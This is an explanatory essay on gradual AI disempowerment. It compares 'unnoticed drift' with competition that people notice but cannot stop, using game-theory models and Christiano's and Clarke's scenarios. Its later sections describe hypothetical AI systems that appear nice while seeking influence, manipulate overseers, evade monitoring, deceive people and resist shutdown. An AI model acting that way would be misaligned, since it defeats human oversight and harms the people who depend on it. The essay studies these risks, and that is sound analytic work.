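# Do gradual AI disempowerment scenarios assume that people fail to notice, or that they notice and cannot stop?

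## What are gradual disempowerment scenarios, and why does it matter whether anyone notices?

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over roles that people now fill. The name dates from January 2025, though the idea is older. Researchers use it for scenarios in which humanity loses control of its future without a sudden takeover. In these scenarios, companies and governments hand more of their decisions to AI systems, people get more of their news, art and companionship from machines, and eventually what people want has little effect on how society develops.

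Most writing about catastrophic AI risk has concerned a fast takeover, in which a misaligned AI system (one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended) hides those goals while it is weak, then seizes power too quickly for anyone to respond. A gradual scenario requires no plot or sudden leap in ability. Humanity could lose influence through the combined effect of many owners' choices, even if each AI system does roughly what its owner asks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local and often rational delegations, in which people hand over to AI systems decisions or work they used to do themselves. The paper also points out that humanity as a whole has no seat of authority and no explicit objectives. As a result, nobody is responsible for keeping track of the combined effect of these delegations.

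According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people might stay numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered if they had lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen in a country that still holds elections if its voters' formal authority no longer had any effect. A loss of influence that people could still reverse would not meet this definition. Deciding which kinds of influence count, and whose, involves a value judgment, so two careful observers could disagree about whether disempowerment had happened.

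The older of the two central texts is *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It has two parts. In one, machine learning makes society very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, and these proxies (such as reported crime for actual crime) diverge from what people care about. In the other, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy and government until a sudden breakdown from which people cannot recover.

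The newer text, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), gave the idea its name. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that this dependence weakens as AI becomes more competitive than people. Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state then reinforce one another.

The wider field treats gradual disempowerment as a real possibility that few people have studied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists gradual, systemic change among the ways people could lose control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review by many experts, distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine their overseers, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI and stop meaningfully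 overseeing them. It deals almost entirely with the active kind and notes that the passive kind has had particularly little study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still called it "highly speculative" that many small losses of personal autonomy could add up to effects on a whole society.

Gradual disempowerment leaves people time to respond, so anyone who describes such a scenario has to explain why people don't use that time. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that existing scenarios lack a good explanation. He complains that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as if people would never reflect on what was happening to them.

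There are two ways to answer Jedlička. One is that the decline may continue because people do not recognise it in time ("unnoticed drift"). The other is that people may recognise it but fail to stop it, because each company or state loses by stopping alone and no enforceable agreement exists ("noticed-but-unstoppable competition"). Jedlička's point about reflection is a problem only for the first answer, since the second could be true however much people reflect. His point about opposition bears on both, because people who see a decline may organise against it.

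### Failing to see a problem and failing to act on it

The distinction is older than the debate about AI. In the lecture *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), the geographer Jared Diamond asked how whole societies could destroy the resources they lived on. The lecture shares its title and main scheme with a chapter of his book *Collapse* (2005). His students could not understand how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last palm tree. The scholar Joseph Tainter had found such behaviour so unlikely that he rejected environmental mismanagement as a cause of ancient collapses. He reasoned, as people often do about AI, that a complex society would see the damage and take rational steps.

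(The Easter Island story is itself in dispute. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo published a book-length rebuttal in 2011, and the research that Discover describes points to a resilient farming society. Diamond's scheme does not depend on that case.)

Diamond sorts the failures into four stages, whose borders he admits are fuzzy.

A group may fail to anticipate a problem because it has never experienced anything similar, has forgotten the experience, or reasons from a false analogy. The Vikings who settled Iceland reasoned from a false analogy with Norway, where heavy clay soil stays in place after people clear the trees. Icelandic soil is light volcanic ash. The settlers cleared the forest for pasture, and within a few generations half the topsoil had eroded into the sea. Many people expect AI to create new human work, as earlier machines did. If Kulveit and colleagues are right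 that AI can substitute for human thinking almost everywhere, that expectation also rests on a false analogy.

Once the problem has arrived, the group may fail to notice it. Sometimes the cause is invisible, as the loss of soil nutrients was before chemical analysis. Sometimes the people in charge are too far away to see it. More often, the problem is a slow trend that is hard to see among large ups and downs.

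Diamond's next kind of failure, which he considers perhaps the most common and most surprising, is that a group sees the problem and does not try to solve it. Much of this behaviour is rational in the economist's narrow sense. Sometimes a few people gain a great deal from the harm, while everyone else loses only a little and has small reason to fight it. In other cases, each user of a shared resource reasons that restraint is pointless, because someone else will catch any fish he leaves in the sea. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. Other failures to try are irrational. Diamond cites surveys of people who live downstream of a high dam, in which fear of the dam bursting rises with proximity but drops to zero within the last few miles. He attributes this to psychological denial. Such denial is hard to classify as either not seeing or not acting, since the people under the dam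 have all the information they need.

Finally, a group may try to solve the problem and fail. The task may be beyond its means, or the effort may be too small and start too late, as with efforts to control the rabbits and foxes that Europeans brought to Australia.

Unnoticed drift is a failure to perceive the problem. When people notice but competition keeps them from stopping, the failure is mostly one of not trying, as when fishing boats keep overfishing because each would lose out by holding back alone. It becomes a failure to succeed where some countries or companies attempt restraint but can't make it hold. One society can go through several of these stages in turn. It may notice nothing for twenty years, then see the whole problem after the tools it would have used are gone.

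### How slow change escapes attention

Diamond borrows the politicians' phrase "creeping normalcy" for a decline so slow that each year looks much like the last. People's sense of what is normal shifts with the decline, and it can take decades before someone realises how much better things used to be. His example is global warming, in which a small yearly rise is hidden by swings of several degrees from one summer to the next. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a related effect that he called shifting baselines. He observed that each generation of fisheries biologists measured change from the start of its own careers and ignored earlier baselines, so it left out earlier losses. This effect occurs as young observers replace old ones, whereas creeping normalcy can affect one person within a lifetime.

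A clerk who joins an office where AI already chooses whom to hire has no earlier arrangement to compare it with. But if the whole decline in human influence took ten or fifteen years, most adults would remember how it began, so shifting baselines wouldn't explain much.

### Why people who see a problem may stay trapped

The standard model of a trap that everyone can see is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

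The same structure can arise between companies. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to leave important decisions to people or delegate them to an AI system that decides faster and more cheaply. Each would most like to delegate while the other holds back, because it would win the other's customers. The next best outcome is for both to hold back, because neither loses customers to the other and people keep control. Both delegating is worse than that, and holding back alone is worst. The table below ranks the outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

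| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps people in charge** | Company 2, rival 2 | Company 0, rival 3 |
| **Company delegates** | Company 3, rival 0 | Company 1, rival 1 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets 3 by delegating and 2 by holding back. If the rival delegates, the company gets 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back. Delegating is better for the company either way, and the same is true for its rival, so both delegate and get 1 each, when both could have had 2 by holding back. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to exploit the other's restraint (3 here), R is the reward for joint restraint (2), P is the punishment for joint defection (1), and S is the "sucker's" payoff for restraint alone (0). The drop from 1 to 0 is an example of competitive pressure, meaning the penalty in profit, power or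 survival for delegating less than one's rivals.

The argument holds even when both players know everything about each other, because each needs to know only its own payoffs. Knowledge can even lead a player to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which only one player is tempted to exploit the other. The second would prefer to cooperate if the first did, but it knows the first will not, so it defects too.

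The model covers only a single round with no binding agreement. In 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The players did not defect every time, because repetition let each reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Whether real competition over AI is more like the single round or the long series is an empirical question.

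For a fact to be common knowledge, everyone must know it, everyone must know that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose students each know that the instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone knows. Once one of them says so aloud, each also knows that the rest know. *Common Knowledge*, a page on the blog Melting Asphalt, gives the political example of a dictatorship whose citizens may all know from experience that the regime is terrible without knowing that their neighbours think so too.

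This can decide the outcome when the payoffs differ slightly from those in the table. If the 3s and the 2s are swapped, each company prefers joint restraint to a lone advantage. Neither then wants to break a shared restraint, but a company that doubts its rival will still delegate, for fear of being left with 0. A public and credible statement may give both companies the assurance they lack, where a private report to each would not. The same statement would not change the outcome under the original payoffs.

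### What follows for prevention

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 gives both kinds of cause. People may stop overseeing AI systems because they trust them too much, and competition may push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. The two causes call for different remedies. Where people trust AI too much, or have not realised how much they have handed over, better information may be enough. A good measure of human influence, published early, would give voters and legislators a reason to act while their votes and laws still have force. But a company caught in the prisoner's dilemma could believe the same figures and go on delegating, because it would still lose out by stopping alone. Only a change in incentives would help it, such as an enforced rule that also binds its rivals.

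The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers lack empirical methods for detecting or measuring a society-wide erosion of autonomy. Developing those methods requires different people, money and kinds of political will than negotiating enforceable agreements, so anyone deciding which to do first needs to know whether to expect people to miss the erosion or to notice it and be unable to stop it.

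## How can one tell which assumption a scenario makes?

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would "notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it" and answer "Not necessarily." That answer would be right whether people failed to notice or noticed and then failed to coordinate. Scenarios are easy to read both ways because "noticing" and "being unable to stop" each cover several different situations.

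### Who notices, and what they notice

The public, experts and decision-makers may notice at different times, and some may never notice. Suppose a tax office lets an AI system decide which appeals to reject. The staff may know within months that nobody can explain the decisions any more, while the minister sees only that the backlog has shrunk. In a similar business example from Diamond, the largest private landowner in Montana was a timber company based in Seattle, whose executives might not realise that their forests had a serious weed problem. If a scenario's author writes that "society" noticed, one can ask whether the people who noticed had any power to act.

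People can also notice more or less of the problem. Some have only a vague unease. Others see the trend, for example that officials make a smaller share of decisions each year. Fewer may understand the cause. According to Diamond, the US Forest Service tried for nearly a century to put out every fire by ten o'clock on the morning after it was reported. Everyone could see the fires, but it took the service that long to realise that frequent small fires burn off dead wood, and that putting them out left fuel for much larger ones. People who sense that they are losing influence but blame the wrong cause may likewise campaign hard for remedies that don't help or that make things worse.

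Irreversibility is probably the hardest thing to notice, because it concerns the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have in a given state of the world from how likely they are to lose it for good. A government could correctly see that it has delegated a great deal but wrongly believe that it can take everything back whenever it likes. It would then have little reason to accept the downsides of doing so now.

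Common knowledge also matters. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

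Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while watching the others, who are also trying to seem calm. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. But people leave when they hear it because they know everyone else has heard it too, and nobody will think them foolish for leaving. The experiment lasted minutes and involved small groups, so we can't infer from it whether millions of people would behave this way for a decade. But it shows that people can see a danger and do nothing even when they aren't competing with each other.

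### What it means to be unable to stop

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company or state cannot stop alone only in a weak sense. It could hold back if it accepted the disadvantage, and it would hold back if its rivals had to do the same.

Rivals that want to hold back together may still fail to do so. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states that want to cooperate must first agree on terms and then make sure that everyone keeps to them. There are nearly always many possible versions of a treaty, and each state prefers a different one. Neither side knows the least that the other would accept, so both may bluff or hold out. Two states could agree that unlimited military delegation to AI would ruin them both and still spend years arguing over which systems to ban.

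Parties who have agreed on terms may still be tempted to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from David Hume in which two farmers, whose corn ripens at different times, each need the other's help at harvest. Whoever received help first would have nothing further to gain by returning it, so the other farmer refuses to help first and both lose part of their crop. The farmers agree on the terms and foresee the outcome, but they have no way to make a promise binding.

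Fearon's main finding is that when states expect to deal with one another for a long time, an agreement can be easier to enforce but harder to reach. The threat of future retaliation discourages states from breaking the agreement, but favourable terms are also more valuable, so each state has more reason to hold out for them. An agreement on AI that would fix the balance of power for generations might therefore be unusually hard to negotiate, even if the parties could enforce it well.

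People may also be unable to stop even when united. Montana loses hundreds of millions of dollars a year fighting introduced weeds such as leafy spurge, whose roots go down 20 feet. Diamond stresses that Montanans see the weeds and try to get rid of them, but the task is too hard at present. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano described an AI version in which people delegate work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system they had built could stop them from undoing the change. A treaty between governments would not help at that stage, because the governments would no longer be able to carry it out.

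### Two questions to put to a scenario

Few authors say which of these situations they mean, so it helps to change one thing in the story and see whether the ending stays the same.

One test is to ask what would happen if, while people still had the means to act, everyone learned of the trend, its cause and the risk that it would become irreversible. Everyone would also have to know that the others knew. If the loss of human influence would then stop, the scenario depends on people failing to notice it.

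**Would disempowerment still happen if the actors could make an enforceable agreement but their beliefs stayed the same?** If not, they already knew enough to want an agreement and only lacked a way to make one, so the scenario assumes competition that people notice but cannot stop.

Two of Diamond's cases show the difference. If the first settlers of Iceland had understood how fragile their soil was, most would presumably have kept the trees that held their pasture in place. Telling fishing crews that stocks are falling does much less to prevent overfishing, because each crew still expects others to catch whatever it leaves. The crews need an enforced limit on catches. The Icelanders would have had no reason to accept a limit on felling trees while they believed the soil was safe.

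Disempowerment may continue in a scenario if the actors know what is happening but have no agreement to stop, and also if they have an agreement but don't know what is happening. In that case, either they need both to stop, or they could not stop even with both. To tell which, one can assume they have both and check whether disempowerment still continues.

The word "early" matters because of a third pattern, late recognition, in which people become certain of the decline only after they have lost the means to reverse it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of a similar pattern, in which human control decreases subtly and people might not detect the change before they have ceded authority. *What failure looks like* includes an example in which military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored.

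In a scenario where people recognize the problem late, by the end they have noticed and cannot stop. That ending is a poor guide to prevention, because twenty years earlier they may have had the power to stop without knowing that they needed to. Late recognition can also follow a long period of competition, in which people suspected the truth but weren't sure enough to accept the sacrifices an agreement would require. The ending therefore shows only when people became certain, and the two questions are still needed to find out what would have helped before then.

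### A model of delegation

A small model makes the two questions more precise. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and comes from no published study.

Suppose that *n* companies or states each choose whether to delegate important decisions to AI. An actor that delegates gains *g* but imposes a loss of ℓ on every actor, itself included, because delegating weakens the human influence they all depend on. If *k* actors delegate, each of them gets *g* − *k*ℓ, and each of the others gets −*k*ℓ.

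Delegating changes an actor's own payoff by *g* − ℓ, whatever the others do. An informed actor will therefore refrain alone only if ℓ is greater than *g*. If all actors delegate, each gets *g* − *n*ℓ. When ℓ is greater than *g*/*n*, this is less than the 0 each would get if all refrained. So when ℓ is between *g*/*n* and *g*, each actor does better by delegating, even though all end up worse off than if none had.

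With *g* = 3 and *n* = 2, that range runs from 1.5 to 3. Here are the payoffs when ℓ = 4, which is above it:

| ℓ = 4 | B refrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B −1 |
| **A delegates** | A −1, B −4 | A −5, B −5 |

If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and −1 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets −4 by refraining and −5 by delegating. Refraining is better either way, so information alone stops delegation. Now let ℓ = 2:

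| ℓ = 2 | B refrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B 1 |
| **A delegates** | A 1, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Delegating leaves each actor 1 better off whatever the other does, and this gain represents competitive pressure in the model. Both delegate and end up at −1, although both know they could have had 0 if neither had delegated.

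So far the actors have known the true value of ℓ. Suppose instead that ℓ is 4 and both believe it is 1. Each then expects 3 − 2 = 1 if both delegate, which looks better than restraint, but actually gets −5. This is unnoticed drift, and offering a binding agreement would not stop it, because both actors think they would lose by signing.

The table below combines true and mistaken beliefs. It assumes that the agreement takes effect only if both actors sign, and that neither can then break it. Real agreements would need ways to detect and penalize violations.

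| True ℓ | Believed ℓ | If they learn the truth but have no agreement | If they can sign an agreement but keep their beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Both refrain | Neither signs |
| 2 | 2 | Both delegate | Both sign |
| 2 | 1 | Both delegate | Neither signs |
| 4 | 2 | Both refrain | Both sign |

In the row where ℓ is 2 and the actors believe it is 1, neither remedy is enough alone. Learning the truth would make both actors want an agreement, but without one they would go on delegating. An agreement would protect them, but they won't sign it until they learn the truth. Inside the range from 1.5 to 3, actors need both the knowledge and the agreement. In the last row, they underestimate the harm but already know enough to sign, so either remedy would work.

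More actors make the problem worse. With *n* = 10 and *g* still 3, the range of ℓ in which information is not enough widens to 0.3–3. If ℓ = 0.5 and there are two actors, each gains 3 − 1 = 2 when both delegate, so there is nothing to prevent. With ten actors all delegating, each ends up with 3 − 5 = −2, but would lose a further 2.5 by holding back alone.

One can also fix the total harm each delegator causes and divide it equally among the group. If that total is 20, each of two actors bears 10, far more than the gain of 3, so an informed actor refrains. With ten actors, each bears only 2, so an informed actor delegates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same effect in public goods games, where players choose whether to contribute to a common fund. As the group grows, each player gets back a smaller share of the benefit from their own contribution, while contributing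 costs the same. The encyclopedia also cites Brennan and Brooks's argument that in more realistic cases the temptation not to contribute depends on how many others contribute, not on the size of the group.

### What the model leaves out

Gains and losses arrive together in the model, so actors who underestimated ℓ would find out almost immediately. Drift can last only if the losses come late or are hard to trace to their cause. Delay also makes a known loss less of a deterrent. An actor who discounts the future by 7 percent a year gives a loss ten years away about half its full value. A true loss of 4 then counts as about 2, which is small enough that even a perfectly informed actor delegates.

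The model also leaves out irreversibility. Its actors choose only once, so nothing they do can take away a later choice. In a gradual scenario, each year of delegation might make it harder to go back, for instance because nobody had trained replacements for the people who used to do the work. People would have to learn the truth and reach an agreement before going back became impossible, and negotiations alone could take up much of that time.

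Real actors are also unequal. Suppose the owners of one company can shield themselves, so that each delegator does them only 1 unit of harm but does their rival 2. They gain if both companies delegate, so they will refuse an agreement not to, even though they understand everything. Diamond thinks the Dutch take flooding seriously partly because rich and poor alike live below sea level, and the decision-makers know that a burst dike would drown them too. With AI, many of the people who stand to lose influence may be employees and voters who are not among the *n* actors.

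Finally, every act of delegation in the model is equally harmful. If human influence instead collapsed beyond a certain point, knowing where that point was could make cooperation possible without changing anyone's basic aims. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains how this works for large polluters. Cutting emissions is in a country's own interest if its cuts are necessary to avoid catastrophe and it is confident that enough other countries will make cuts too.

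Laboratory experiments support this, provided people know where the danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that fear of crossing a dangerous threshold made collective action almost certain, even if players were unsure how bad the consequences would be. When players were unsure where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews similar experiments, in which players pay into a common effort to avoid heavy losses for everyone. Groups facing an uncertain threshold usually failed, though they cooperated more than groups with no threshold.

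Kulveit and colleagues say research is still needed to locate any such tipping points in gradual disempowerment. Governments could therefore understand the trend and its cause and still fail to cooperate, because nobody could tell them how much more delegation was safe.

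## What does "What failure looks like" assume?

Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes what might happen if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. In the comments, he said his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If people did fail, he mostly pictured them coming fairly close to success, having worked on safety and avoided the most obvious disasters.

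Wei Dai, a commenter, suggested several other routes to catastrophe. Christiano replied that he wanted to show failure under "business as usual", so that readers could separate objections to the risk itself from objections to things that would make it worse, such as fast takeoff, war and "people being asleep at the wheel". He therefore means the story to work even if people are paying attention. But much of the post is about how people can pay attention and still not understand what they see.

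### Part I: getting what you measure

Goals are easier to pursue when progress can be measured quickly, and Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning will widen this gap. It lets people search through a huge number of strategies for the one that works best, but only if they can score the results. For example, a campaigner who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob figure out whether electing Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

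In "What failure looks like", companies, police forces and legislatures give AI systems proxies for their goals to pursue. A police force, for example, reduces complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Investors still own profitable companies, but when they try to use the profits to affect the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

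For a while, people recognise these problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. Something like this has already happened without advanced AI. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime. It affects officers' pay and promotion, and it led them to under-report crime. One year in New York, official figures showed an 80 percent fall in crime, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 percent. The tampering was discovered, but Clarke worries that similar tampering by AI systems would be harder to catch, because people can't easily tell how these systems reach their decisions. The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments, saying that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than people, though perhaps not if one system replaces a whole institution.

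In Christiano's story, people can no longer repair the system by reasoning about it once it becomes too complex. They then use trial and error for the repairs too, which also requires a measurable goal. For example, a police force might train an AI watchdog to minimise confirmed cases of abuse, and the watchdog could meet that goal by confirming fewer cases.

After this, Christiano writes, there may be no single point at which "consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Awareness varies from group to group:

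- Many members of the public have a vague sense that something has gone wrong. They may push hard for reform, but they mostly push in the wrong direction.
- Intellectual elites are truly uncertain whether the situation is good or bad. People really are getting richer, and the loss of control looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There are reasonable arguments about whether the AI systems' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.
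- Some states see enough to "really put on the brakes", but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

Legislation makes this worse. Lawmakers use AI to write laws that seem to address real problems, and eventually the easiest way to give that impression is to weaken people's ability to perceive the problems and to tell them more convincing stories about where the world is going. An ordinary slow trend is hard to see, but this process would also make people worse at seeing it. How far it could go depends on how persuasive AI becomes.

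Christiano wrote in the comments that people could probably train AI systems to take only actions whose predicted results look acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and understanding the problem would require grasping facts too complicated for humans to comprehend.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* gives a historical reason to doubt this. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a diet by common sense.

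Dantzig's case supports the early part of Christiano's story, in which people catch bad proxies and fix them. It is weaker evidence about the later part, because a plan to drink 500 gallons of vinegar is obviously bad, and Christiano is worried about plans that look good to everyone who checks them.

### Does Part I depend on competition?

In the passage about states that brake and fall behind, people clearly notice the problem but competition keeps them from stopping. The AI researcher Richard Ngo took competition to be the main force in Part I and doubted that it was strong enough. He pointed out that the biggest technology companies have hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, so they can afford to give up some profit, and that governments already regulate finance and health care heavily to prevent much smaller harms. He also expected unprecedented support for stopping a catastrophe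 on this scale. He thought an automated economy might even be easier to understand than today's, since planners could track many more variables.

Christiano replied that he was not positing any change in the strength of competition. He was positing that measurable goals become much easier to achieve compared with other goals. Organisations that pursue them do better and come to control a growing share of resources. He did disagree with Ngo "fairly strongly" about how much competition there is, but did not consider the point central. (Ngo later stopped fully endorsing his critique, because he had taken Part I to be about narrow AI tools and Christiano had not meant it that way.)

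In this reply, competition can drive unnoticed drift as well as trap people who have noticed the harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, both companies see the harm and delegate anyway, but nobody has to face that choice in the process Christiano describes. If two charities compete for donations and one uses AI to maximise the number of people it reports helping, it may outgrow the other even if both sets of managers sincerely think they are doing good.

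Ngo also expected people to study deployed systems much more carefully than they could during training, with whole academic disciplines perhaps spending years analysing what the most powerful systems were doing. Christiano expected developers to use the results to choose their systems, which would favour systems that do well on the new tests too. In his simplified example, people judge an AI's work after a week during training and after a year once it is deployed, but they really care about how it looks after a century. A system could pass both tests and still fail in the long run. If he is right, better monitoring would help only if it measured something closer to what people care about.

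### Part II: systems that seek influence

In Part II, developers train AI by searching through many possible patterns of behaviour and keeping the ones that score well. Suppose one of these patterns produces a system that understands the world and seeks influence for its own purposes. It will try to score well, because developers give influence to systems that do. Its score won't distinguish it from a system that is only trying to do the job.

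Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. It might happen often, because influence is useful for many different goals, while the developers intended a specific one. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence in this way.

If influence-seeking systems do appear, they are hard to remove. When people give more power to systems that seem nice, the best way for a system to gain influence is to seem nice. People can build what Christiano calls "immune systems" to find and suppress influence-seekers, but these work only while they have a better understanding than the influence-seekers do. Once AI can outthink people, the immune systems must themselves be largely AI, and they may start seeking influence too.

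At first, the influence-seekers provide useful services and sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company disappears with its customers' money, or a police system starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. Christiano expects that "there will likely be a general understanding of this dynamic," but people lack a good estimate of how large the danger is. Countermeasures may also be expensive if there is no good technical solution. Society may therefore fail to respond until it gets a clear warning, and if it is good at stopping small failures early, it may never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

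Two later discussions complicate this point about warnings. Clarke thinks that if change is very fast, the first warning could be fatal, and that if it is very slow, warnings might not appear or people might ignore them. In a review posted under *What failure looks like*, niplav pointed out that an influence-seeking system has a reason to act before its rivals. A system that acted too early would make people more likely to respond. Christiano's story works only if most of the systems are patient, or at least if the impatient ones fail in ways that people mistake for ordinary faults.

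Eventually, society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seekers then have less reason to behave, because how much they would control after a catastrophe matters more for their goals than staying on good terms with existing institutions. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail and disrupt others, and frightened people would make things worse. To survive, people would need to have reduced their dependence beforehand, which would take a large and possibly very expensive effort.

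### Why people don't take back control

In a 2021 interview, AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Christiano why people could not simply take back the work they had delegated. Christiano said that people would depend on AI workers, that agreeing to opt out together may be very hard, and that people may be unsure whether things are going well or badly. His answer therefore includes both difficulty stopping and difficulty noticing the problem.

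In his default picture, though, people resist surprisingly little. He told Filan that people probably "won't actually make much effort" and will understand less and less of what is going on. He compared them to a very rich man whose instructions never lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

Jedlička's complaint about the lack of meaningful opposition seems to apply here, although Christiano is describing only the cases where people fail, and he expects that in those cases they don't push back very hard. If people were really unhappy with AI systems that had the wrong goals, he expects something more like violent conflict than gradual drift. The slow version of his story therefore depends on weak resistance, and he doesn't fully explain why resistance would be weak.

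The decline might also be short. Christiano told Filan that AI would probably take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour basically obsolete. In the comments, he wrote that Part I covers the last period when people could still have changed the outcome, and that this period might look very brief to an outsider. At that pace, complexity and speed are more likely than shifting baselines to hide the problem.

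Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the situation in Part I could last. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage, including manipulation by social media systems that maximise clicks. If they have already lost the power to reverse it, he argued, they will lose almost all control. He therefore expected one of these two extremes, though he could also imagine AI systems taking over some countries while people keep control of others.

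Christiano did not answer this point in the thread, but a commenter called SoerenMind did. SoerenMind agreed that one of the extremes was likely in the end, but argued that AI systems with slightly wrong goals might also pursue the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The plan would most plausibly work if people could check the proposed solutions, and in that case supervising AI would have been fairly easy to begin with. So Shulman's remedy requires the ability to tell a good result from one that only looks good, which people in Part I are losing.

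Christiano responded to a similar question in the exchange with Ngo. He said people could keep working on alignment and keep failing, because the problem is too hard or because most of the money goes to irrelevant research. They might not invest heavily until five or ten years before AI causes explosive growth. They might try to replace the systems they have deployed and fail. Or everything might look fine to them because they have permanently lost the ability to perceive or act in the real world. In that last case, nobody would ever notice the failure.

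### Clarke's five mechanisms

Christiano says little about why the world of Part I would become permanent. Clarke proposes five mechanisms of lock-in, a state that people can no longer reverse even if they want to. The table sorts them by whether people fail to see the problem or fail to act on it.

| Mechanism | How it prevents a reversal | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up AI loses out to those who keep it | Failure to act |
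| Regulatory capture | People who profit from AI lobby against limits | Failure to act |
| Genuine ambiguity | Good statistics make it hard to argue that anything is wrong | Failure to see |
| Dependency and deskilling | People no longer have the skills to manage without AI | Failure to act, even if everyone agrees |
| Opposition from AI systems | AI systems deceive people or resist changes | Either |

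The categories overlap in practice. Clarke illustrates short-term incentives with a police chief who knows that a crime-prediction algorithm is biased. Dropping it would probably raise reported crime and damage the chief's career, so the chief keeps it. Shah replied that it isn't obvious the chief is wrong, because human officers are biased too and cost more. The apparent failure to act is therefore partly a dispute about whether there is a problem, and Clarke notes that such disputes make collective action harder.

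To illustrate dependency, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but they would be unlikely to give up electricity. With AI, they might also have closed most of the medical and law schools that could have trained people to replace it.

His best historical case is probably the colonisation of New Zealand, which combines several mechanisms. Māori tribes wanted British guns because their rivals had them, and the Musket Wars devastated tribes that had none. Trade also made the Māori richer at first. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848, the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British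 were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. The chiefs could see the settlers arriving and the land changing hands, but early on it was much harder to see that they might never get their influence back. Each tribe also had an urgent reason to keep trading.

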